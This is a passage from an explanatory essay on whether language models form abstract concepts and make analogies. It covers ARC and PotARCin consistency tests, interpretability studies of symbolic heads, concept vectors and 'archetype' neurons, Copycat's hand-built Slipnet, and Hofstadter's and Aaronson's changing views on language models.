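A single test per task would have hidden most of this inconsistency. But solving all ten is a strict requirement, and a solver can fail it without using a shortcut. A solver that always had the right rule but miscopied one grid in twenty would get all ten right only 60 per cent of the time. Mondorf and colleagues did not ask the models for their rules, and they compared the models with one another instead of with people.

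They also trained a small network with 18 million parameters from scratch on the same tasks. With three examples per task, it solved all ten tests for 2 per cent of the tasks, and with 24 examples it did so for 58 per cent, far more than any of the language models. So a network that has seen only these grids can become quite consistent with enough examples. Consistency shows that a solver has learned one task's rule, but not that it has a concept it could use in a different task.

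To look for shared concepts more directly, Mondorf and colleagues examined Qwen3.5-27B's internal activations after it had read a task's three examples. They measured how often two tasks that shared a feature had closer activations than two tasks that did not. Chance would give 50 per cent. At the layer where the pattern was clearest, the figure was 73 per cent for tasks with the same action, such as recolouring or removal, and 65 per cent for tasks with the same ConceptARC concept. Matching the tasks for visual similarity lowered the figure for actions only slightly, to 72 per cent.

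The model thus represents some tasks that look different as similar, grouping them more by what happens to the objects than by relations such as "inside". Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that it relies on this grouping to solve the tasks. One could test this by changing the internal numbers for a recolouring task to resemble those for a removal task, and checking whether the model starts removing objects.

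### Using one rule in five ways

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, test whether a model can do anything with a rule besides produce the next output. The name refers to "Potemkin understanding", a term for passing a test without the understanding that a person would need to pass it. After seeing a puzzle's examples, the model has to do five things, each in a separate session:

- **Definition:** write a Python program that carries out the rule on many new grids.
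- **Classification:** decide which of five pairs of grids follow the rule, without a mistake.
- **Constrained generation:** make up a new pair that follows it.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks the rule, without changing it too much.
- **Inversion:** find an input that would lead to a given output. In the middle-colour puzzle, the row 7 4 1 would be a correct input for the output 4.

The main test used the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The "all five" column shows how often a model passed every part for the same puzzle:

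| Model | Ordinary ARC test | All five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored between 84 and 89 per cent on the ordinary test, but passed all five parts about 47 and 58 per cent of the time. Kimi had the lowest ordinary score of the five models, but passed all five parts about as often as Claude. On the team's 50 new handmade puzzles, no model passed all five parts more than 8 per cent of the time.

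Much of the drop comes from requiring five passes instead of one. A model that passed each part 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 33 per cent of the time. Beger, Yi and Mitchell checked for this effect on 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. They found a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials when they tested it once on each of the five parts, and in 20.2 per cent when they tested it five times on a single part. Using different kinds of test therefore added only about 5 percentage points. The results with constrained generation were noisy. Without it, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 per cent, so almost all the failures could have come from repetition alone.

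They also report that models contradict their own rules. When a model had written a correct program but made a mistake on another part, the mistaken answer agreed with the program only about 21 per cent of the time. A low figure is expected, because a correct program will almost always disagree with a wrong answer. The useful finding is that models make such mistakes at all. The model could not see its program while working on the other part, so it may have guessed a different rule the second time.

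The classification results are more informative. Some of the invalid pairs contained wrong outputs drawn by people, and these were generally the hardest for the models to reject. On the new puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 47 per cent of the human-made errors, but at most 3 per cent of those from any automatic method. People's errors often follow a slightly different reading of the examples, so rejecting them requires a more exact understanding of the rule.

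No group of people took the five-part test. Many people who fully understand a puzzle could not write a Python program for it, so people would not necessarily pass all five parts.

### Whether newer models close the gap

Beger and colleagues did not classify rules from models newer than o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. But in a small check on GPT-5.2, they replaced the ten digits in ordinary ARC puzzles with symbols such as ! and &. On ARC-AGI-1, its score fell from 77 to 63 per cent in one run and from 81 to 67 per cent in another. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23 per cent to between 13 and 17 per cent.

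The digits are arbitrary, so a solver that treated them only as colours should have done equally well with symbols. Beger and colleagues conclude that training has fitted the model to the usual digits. Symbols might also be harder for the model to read, but that alone would not explain the shortcuts based on number order that Beger and colleagues had found in earlier models.

The PotARCin results for GPT-5.4 and other models suggest that in early 2026, high ordinary scores still overstated how reliably models could use a rule. However, most of these models ran at low reasoning effort, and GPT-5.4 made far fewer mistakes on shuffled alphabets at high effort. None of the three studies includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. These two models' high scores on ARC-AGI-3 do not show whether they prefer intended rules, so the question is open for the strongest models.

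### Can one trust a stated rule?

A model could find an answer in one way and describe a different way of finding it. Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether each rule a model stated matched the grid it produced, including when both were wrong. When tasks were presented as text, the rule matched the grid in 98 per cent of o3's answers, 94.5 per cent of Gemini's and 92 per cent of Claude's.

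This excludes rules unrelated to the answers, but it cannot show which rule the model used to reach them. In test A of the miniature puzzle, "middle colour" and "second smallest number" both give 6, so a model could reach 6 by one rule and report the other. Test B would be better evidence because the two rules give different answers there. Researchers could apply this idea more widely by asking a model for its rule, building a new grid on which that rule and the intended one give different answers, and checking which the model follows.

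Another objection is that people also find the wrong rules. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people. On average, they solved 80 to 90 per cent of them, with up to three attempts at each. Many of those who failed drew the same wrong grid as others, so their mistakes were often shared misreadings rather than random slips. The ConceptARC data can't show how common such misreadings are, because the original study collected rules only for correct answers.

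Beger and colleagues reply that even people's unintended rules usually mention objects and shapes, while the models' unintended rules more often mention cells, rows and numbers. But people were shown pictures, while the models were given numbers. People given rows of digits might also notice which is largest, though nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues accept the point and say they are arguing against inferring humanlike abstraction from a high score. Their evidence does count against that inference, whatever people would do with digits.

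### Mitchell's case for better experiments

Mitchell wants AI researchers to work more like psychologists who study babies and animals, because neither group can assume that its subjects think like adult humans. She makes this case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on her 2025 keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

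One of her examples is an experiment from 2007 in which infants watched a puppet struggle up a hill. One character helped it up and another pushed it down, and most of the infants later reached for the helper. In 2012, another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only in the scenes with the helper. When they moved the bounce to the scenes with the other character, the infants' preference moved too. A much larger study in 37 laboratories later found no preference for the helper. Infants who liked bouncing would have passed the original test without any idea of helping, much as Claude found the middle colour without using the idea of a middle.

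Mitchell proposes six principles for researchers: watch for their tendency to see machines as human, run controls for other explanations, vary the test items, investigate how a system gets its answers, separate performance from competence, and study failures. She regards a stated rule as only a first approximation to an explanation of how the system works. In *On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines* (2026), she again calls for testing robustness and method as well as accuracy. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that the field lacks adequate ways to measure machine cognition.

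Her view of the models is more open to dispute. In an interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she said that making sense of the world and coping with novelty require something like a "world model", and that analogy is very much a part of it. She did not think language models had that capacity yet. GPT-5.4's success with shuffled alphabets is evidence that language models can, at least sometimes, carry a relation into a new setting. Her argument for controlled experiments does not depend on the models failing, and such experiments could also show that a newer model has the ability.

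### When a shortcut might be a concept

An "intended" rule is the one the puzzle's designer had in mind, and a rule can be unintended without being shallow. In one ConceptARC task, the solver has to remove magenta marks outside a shape and keep those inside. Gemini's rule was to remove any magenta cell that touches an empty area reaching the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues class this rule as unintended because it relies on connections between cells instead of the idea of containment.

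"Connected to the edge" is a reasonable definition of "outside", and it works for a closed shape of any size or form. It fails if a mark outside the shape is a large block, because the cells in the middle of the block touch no empty area and would stay. Claude's rule for overlapping shapes is much weaker, because a bottom shape can easily fill most of its bounding box, and the rule would then choose the wrong shape. It would still have passed all three of its task's test grids.

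Beger and colleagues describe unintended rules as different from the human ones, not as incorrect. For predicting whether a solver will succeed on new cases, measuring how far each rule generalizes before it fails would be more useful than sorting rules into two classes. Whether people would find the solver's reasoning natural is a separate question, which matters mainly when they have to work with the solver or anticipate its mistakes.

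It is harder to settle how far a rule *should* extend. In one ARC puzzle, every grid is three cells wide, each row has one grey cell, and the position of that cell determines the row's new colour. One set of program-made variations applies this rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested the models' programs on broader variations of this kind, and the programs passed for only about 3 per cent of the puzzles. The researchers did not count this against the models, because the examples give little reason to expect the broader versions.

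Copycat was built for problems that require slippage, such as applying the change from *abc* to *abd* to *aaabbbccc*. PotARCin keeps its test grids close to the examples and leaves slippage to future work. Testing slippage would require collecting people's answers to grids that differ more from the examples, because the examples alone do not determine which extension is right.

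## Where the concepts come from: hand-built networks, learned ones, and Hofstadter's change of mind

Copycat can make slippages only between concepts that Hofstadter and Mitchell wrote into it. For an engineer, this is the most damaging objection to the approach, because every new domain needs a new set of concepts. The group spent about five years on Seek-Whence, seven on Copycat and six on Seqsee, though part of that time went into the theory rather than hand-coding. A language model, by contrast, can attempt letter strings, grid puzzles and source code with the same weights.

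The designers also set the conceptual depths by generalizing from their own experience, and gave Copycat the resulting numbers. A learning system is supposed to do that generalizing itself.

The group replies that it was studying a different question. Mitchell says Copycat shows how to adapt existing concepts to new situations rather than how to learn new ones. Hofstadter was blunter in a profile by the journalist James Somers, excerpted in The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013), saying, "Very few people are interested in how human intelligence works."

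This is a fair defence of some of the group's claims, because one can study how an adult uses the concept "opposite" without knowing how children acquire it. But nobody knows whether concepts learned from experience would each have a tidy label and a single depth, so the defence gives no reason to expect the mechanism to work for a concept like "friend" or "threat". Mitchell still takes the objection seriously, and lists the hand-built network among the limitations that further research has to overcome.

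Neural networks learn their concepts, but researchers have to find out what the networks have learned. Mitchell gives an example from RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices. Hu and colleagues trained a network on the eight possible answers to each puzzle without the puzzle itself, and it still chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time. The puzzle generator had made each wrong answer by changing one property of the right one, so the right answer was the one whose properties appeared most often among the eight.

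### Concepts as directions

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer of the network changes them. Nobody assigns one of these numbers to "opposite". Researchers look instead for a direction, a particular combination of the numbers that appears whenever the concept is relevant. They often compare two lists, *a* and *b*, by the cosine of the angle between them:

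similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The table below illustrates this with lists of two numbers instead of thousands. The first number is positive for a prompt about antonyms and negative for one about categories, such as "table" and "furniture". The second is positive for an open question and negative for a multiple-choice one.

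| Prompt | One part of the network | Another part |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, open question | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Categories, open question | (−1, 3) | (−3, 1) |
| Antonyms, multiple choice | (1, −3) | (3, −1) |
| Similarity of the first two prompts | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Similarity of the two antonym prompts | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In the first part of the network, the two open questions look alike although they concern different relations, while in the second part the two antonym prompts look alike although their formats differ. How close two concepts are therefore depends on both the context and the part of the network.

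| Property | Slipnet | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of a concept | Designers write it | Training produces it |
| Form of a concept | A named node and the nodes near it | A direction or a set of neurons, which researchers have to find |
| Current relevance | The node's activation | How strongly the activations point in that direction |
| Closeness of two concepts | The length of a link, which shrinks when its label is active | The similarity of two directions, which varies with context |
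| Resistance to slippage | A fixed depth | No known counterpart |
| Slippage | A recorded pair, such as "leftmost" and "rightmost" | No known counterpart |

Hofstadter and Mitchell's condition for slippage is that a concept must have some kind of centre, and a direction that appears in many different prompts seems to meet it. This leaves open whether a model ever replaces one concept with another because an analogy requires it.

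### Roles that any word can fill

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama3-70B, a model with public weights, while it completed patterns of arbitrary words. Here are two problems of the kind they used:

```
Problem 1:  cup tree cup    lamp fish lamp    rope moon ?
Problem 2:  tree cup cup    fish lamp lamp    moon rope ?
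```

The answer to both is "rope". In problem 1 the last word repeats the first (the pattern ABA), and in problem 2 it repeats the second (ABB). The model got 95 per cent of such problems right. Yang and colleagues traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another:

1. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" detect which words in an example are the same. They replace each word with something like a variable, A or B, that stands for its role.
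2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" continue the sequence of variables and predict which comes next.
3. In the later layers, "retrieval heads" look up the word that currently fills that role.

The main test was activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. "Rope" is the answer to both problems, but it has a different role in each. If the middle heads carried the word "rope", copying their output from problem 2 into problem 1 would change nothing. If they carried the role "second word", the model should answer "moon" instead. Patching shifted the model's preference toward "moon", as the second account predicts.

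Yang and colleagues also switched off the heads they had identified, a few at a time, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off other heads from the same layers instead, they had to switch off almost all of them to get the same effect. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the model uses the identified heads for this task.

The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups still contain traces of the particular words. The task is also very simple, since its only relation is sameness. A later paper, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), reports that a model trained for the study developed three first-layer heads with the same behaviour. This makes the mechanism less likely to be peculiar to Llama, but it does not show that the result holds for harder analogies.

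### A stable "antonym" but no stable "next"

In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) asked whether a model represents a relation the same way when the wording around it changes. They gave examples of antonyms, categories and translations to Llama 3.1 models of two sizes, as open questions in different languages and as multiple-choice questions.

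They first examined "function vectors", which earlier researchers had built by adding up the outputs of the attention heads that most affect the answer. These vectors depended heavily on the format of the question. In the larger model, the vectors for multiple-choice questions about antonyms and about categories resembled each other more than they resembled the vectors for open questions about the same relation.

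Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation. They added up the outputs of the best three and called the result a concept vector. Concept vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 when the prompts were in two different languages, and 0.7 when one prompt was an open question and the other was multiple-choice.

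To test whether the model uses these vectors, they mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English-to-French translation, so that either answer would make sense. Adding the concept vector for "antonym" made an antonym more likely, even when the vector came from French prompts. A vector from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect. When the prompt contained no examples, the larger model produced the antonym 2 per cent of the time with a concept vector and 58 per cent of the time with a function vector. The concept vector seems to identify the relation, but the model needs other parts to turn it into an answer.

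Heads scored up to 0.75 for how well their outputs grouped prompts by antonym, category or translation, but none scored above 0.16 for "next" and "previous". Yet the larger model was right 98 per cent of the time on familiar lists such as weekdays and 62 per cent of the time when asked for the item before or after a star, apparently handling the two tasks as separate skills.

This fits the earlier finding that models had trouble with shuffled alphabets. Opiełka and colleagues gave the larger model 20 of Lewis and Mitchell's successor problems in each alphabet. It solved 35 per cent in the normal alphabet, 10 per cent with two letters moved and none with ten or twenty moved. But a model that fails most of the problems even in the normal alphabet is a poor choice for studying how a successful model represents "next". The method also finds only concepts represented as directions, and Opiełka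 and colleagues acknowledge that the model might encode "next" in a more complicated way. Qwen3.8-27B would be a better subject because it did much better on shuffled alphabets and also has public weights.

### Removing a pattern and keeping the topic

That model is the subject of the boldest claim. Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, argues that Qwen3.8-27B stores abstract patterns of relations separately from the topics they apply to. One such pattern is the tipping point, which could describe an ecosystem that suddenly collapses or a parliament that suddenly deadlocks. Nordfors calls these patterns archetypes and tested the claim in four steps:

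1. The model read a short text and named its pattern and its subject.
2. Nordfors set the neurons for the pattern to zero and asked again. In the examples he shows, the model now named a different pattern but still recognised the subject.
3. In two of the texts, he silenced the neurons for the subject instead. The model kept the pattern and lost the subject.
4. He silenced at least as many random neurons, and both answers survived.

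Each set contained 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4 per cent of the total. The same tipping-point set worked on texts from five fields, and the set for spontaneous synchronization worked in English, Chinese and Japanese. On ten of the English texts, silencing a different pattern's neurons left the right pattern in place. This is a more demanding control than silencing random neurons.

Nordfors also mapped 30 models and reports the same arrangement in all of them, with languages in the outer layers, topics inside those and archetypes in the middle. In the Gemma 4 models, however, it appears only in the first layers. He does not disclose how he made the maps. He has released the sets of neurons, so others can repeat the silencing, but they cannot check how he chose the neurons or redraw the maps.

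Nordfors also selected the cases he shows. He wrote the test texts and gives no success rate. Silencing a pattern's neurons removed the pattern on most texts, but he says it left the topic intact less often, and he shows the cases where it did.

Some of the answers can be interpreted in other ways. With the tipping-point neurons silenced, the model called the ecology text "complete nonsense" and its subject "Ecological Nonsense", which suggests it had lost more than one pattern. For a text about competing preprint servers, its answer changed from "network effects" to "self-feeding loop", which counts as losing the pattern even though the two phrases describe much the same thing.

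The examples make it plausible that pattern and topic are partly separable in this model. They are much too weak to support Nordfors's suggestion that this structure is the mechanism of a language model's intelligence. The model only had to name a pattern, and he did not test whether it needs the same neurons to apply a rule from one case to another.

### Stable relations, but no demonstrated slippage

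Slippage is close to re-representation, which Gentner's group uses to handle mismatched wordings. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) defines re-representation more broadly, as changing the description of either situation to improve the match between them. Abstraction, by contrast, makes a concept less specific so that it covers more cases. Evidence of slippage in a language model would have to show that the model's internal description of one situation changes under pressure from the other.

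None of the three studies of pretrained models shows this. Yang and colleagues found roles that stay the same when the words change, but all the examples in a problem follow one rule. Opiełka and colleagues found a relation that survives a change of language. The similarities they measured do shift with context, but they shifted because the format of the question changed, not because the model needed to match two things. When Nordfors silenced a pattern, the model often named a neighbouring one, which looks like slippage but was caused by the silencing. In one answer, with the tipping-point neurons silenced, the model still explained how his text about parliament compares its members to a pile of grains, which suggests that seeing a correspondence doesn't depend on those neurons.

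Researchers could test this directly with patching. They could take activations from a model that has just solved *ijkk* by reversing it, copy them into a run on *ijk*, and see whether the answer moves from *ijl* towards *hjk*. If the same patch also made other reversals more likely, the model would have something like the Slipnet's shared label "opposite". As with the *xyz* problem, researchers would need a newly shuffled alphabet.

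### Hofstadter on language models

In June 2022, Hofstadter described in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* how he and his colleague David Bender had asked GPT-3 absurd questions. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that "there are no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes." But he allowed that networks that also see, hear and act in the world might eventually form flexible concepts. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, published the same month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) listed Hofstadter among those who were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities.

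A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, objected that GPT-3 could recognise nonsense if the prompt gave it that option. Opiełka and colleagues later found that Llama sometimes had the right concept vector and still gave the wrong answer, so a bad answer does not show that a model lacks the concept. They studied later models, so their results do not prove that GPT-3 had concepts.

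By the following summer Hofstadter was much less sure of his views. In Kim's 2023 podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he described the trauma "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had thought of computers as rigid and expected them to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind. He was also surprised that a network in which signals travel in only one direction could produce anything deep. He now felt that the human mind might be less mysterious than he had imagined when he wrote his books.

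He also took the models' words seriously because, in his view, symbols have meaning when they track things in the world consistently over a long time. Chatbots still produced some nonsense, he said, but so much of their output was coherent that "I have to start assigning meaning to the symbols that they're using". He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, and that ideas imply thinking and some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far along it the models were.

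Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, according to the post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, so the change was less sudden than it looked. It also did not make him an admirer of these systems. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) quotes a July 2023 essay in which he called models such as GPT-4 "repellent and threatening to humanity", after a reader had sent him machine-written text in his own voice. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning against treating systems as reliable authorities on the world when they have no experience of anything outside text.

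His later remarks are mixed. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Marcus published a letter from Hofstadter to a reader who believed that language models had become conscious. Hofstadter found nothing resembling "genuine reflection, genuine thinking" in the passages the reader had sent. He blamed the Eliza effect, people's tendency to read understanding into a computer's words. But in *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*, Somers (2025) asked him about current AI research, and he said that it "confirms a lot of my ideas" and that he now wanted creativity to remain a mystery.

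In the letter, Hofstadter judges a particular kind of text, so it need not contradict what he told Somers. In these statements, he gave up his belief about how long machines would take to become fluid, but he did not withdraw his claim that thinking is largely analogy-making. His reactions are not evidence for or against that claim, because he was responding to what the models wrote and could not see how they produced it.

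### Aaronson on self-reference

Many readers of "Gödel, Escher, Bach" remember a different thesis, that intelligence depends on self-reference. Hofstadter uses the term "strange loop" for the way a system comes to represent itself and so to have an "I". Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, argues that AI has refuted the thesis as a claim about intelligence, because AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are well defined enough to judge, and nobody had to build in self-reference. The models' ability to discuss themselves came from learning to discuss everything else.

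Aaronson compares this with ordinary computers, which can run programs that take their own code as input. Any machine that can run every program can do this, so nobody designed the ability separately. He does not count a language model reading its own output as it writes, which he regards as mere feedback.

He also raises the objection that a strange loop might emerge during training, and that the book never said engineers would have to design one. He answers by asking whether anyone who hadn't grown up on the book would find this a useful way to think about language models. That is a reason to doubt that the idea is useful, but it doesn't rule out such a loop. In a comment on the post, Alexis Hunt adds that companies use models to supervise the training of other models, which is at least a limited kind of self-reference. Aaronson leaves open whether consciousness has something to do with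 self-reference.

His argument does not carry over to analogy. Hofstadter said in his 2022 essay that a network with truly flexible concepts would still not be conscious without knowledge of itself. Copycat likewise has flexible concepts but no model of itself.

Nobody built analogy-making into language models either, which counts against the need to write a Slipnet by hand. But training could still have produced analogy-making. Aaronson thinks the old idea that succeeded was that intelligence is prediction and prediction is a form of compression. A model that stores the concept of a tipping point once and applies it to both ecosystems and parliaments needs less room than one that learns each case separately. Training for prediction might therefore favour relations that apply across subjects. Nordfors proposes this explanation for the patterns he reports, but he has not tested it.
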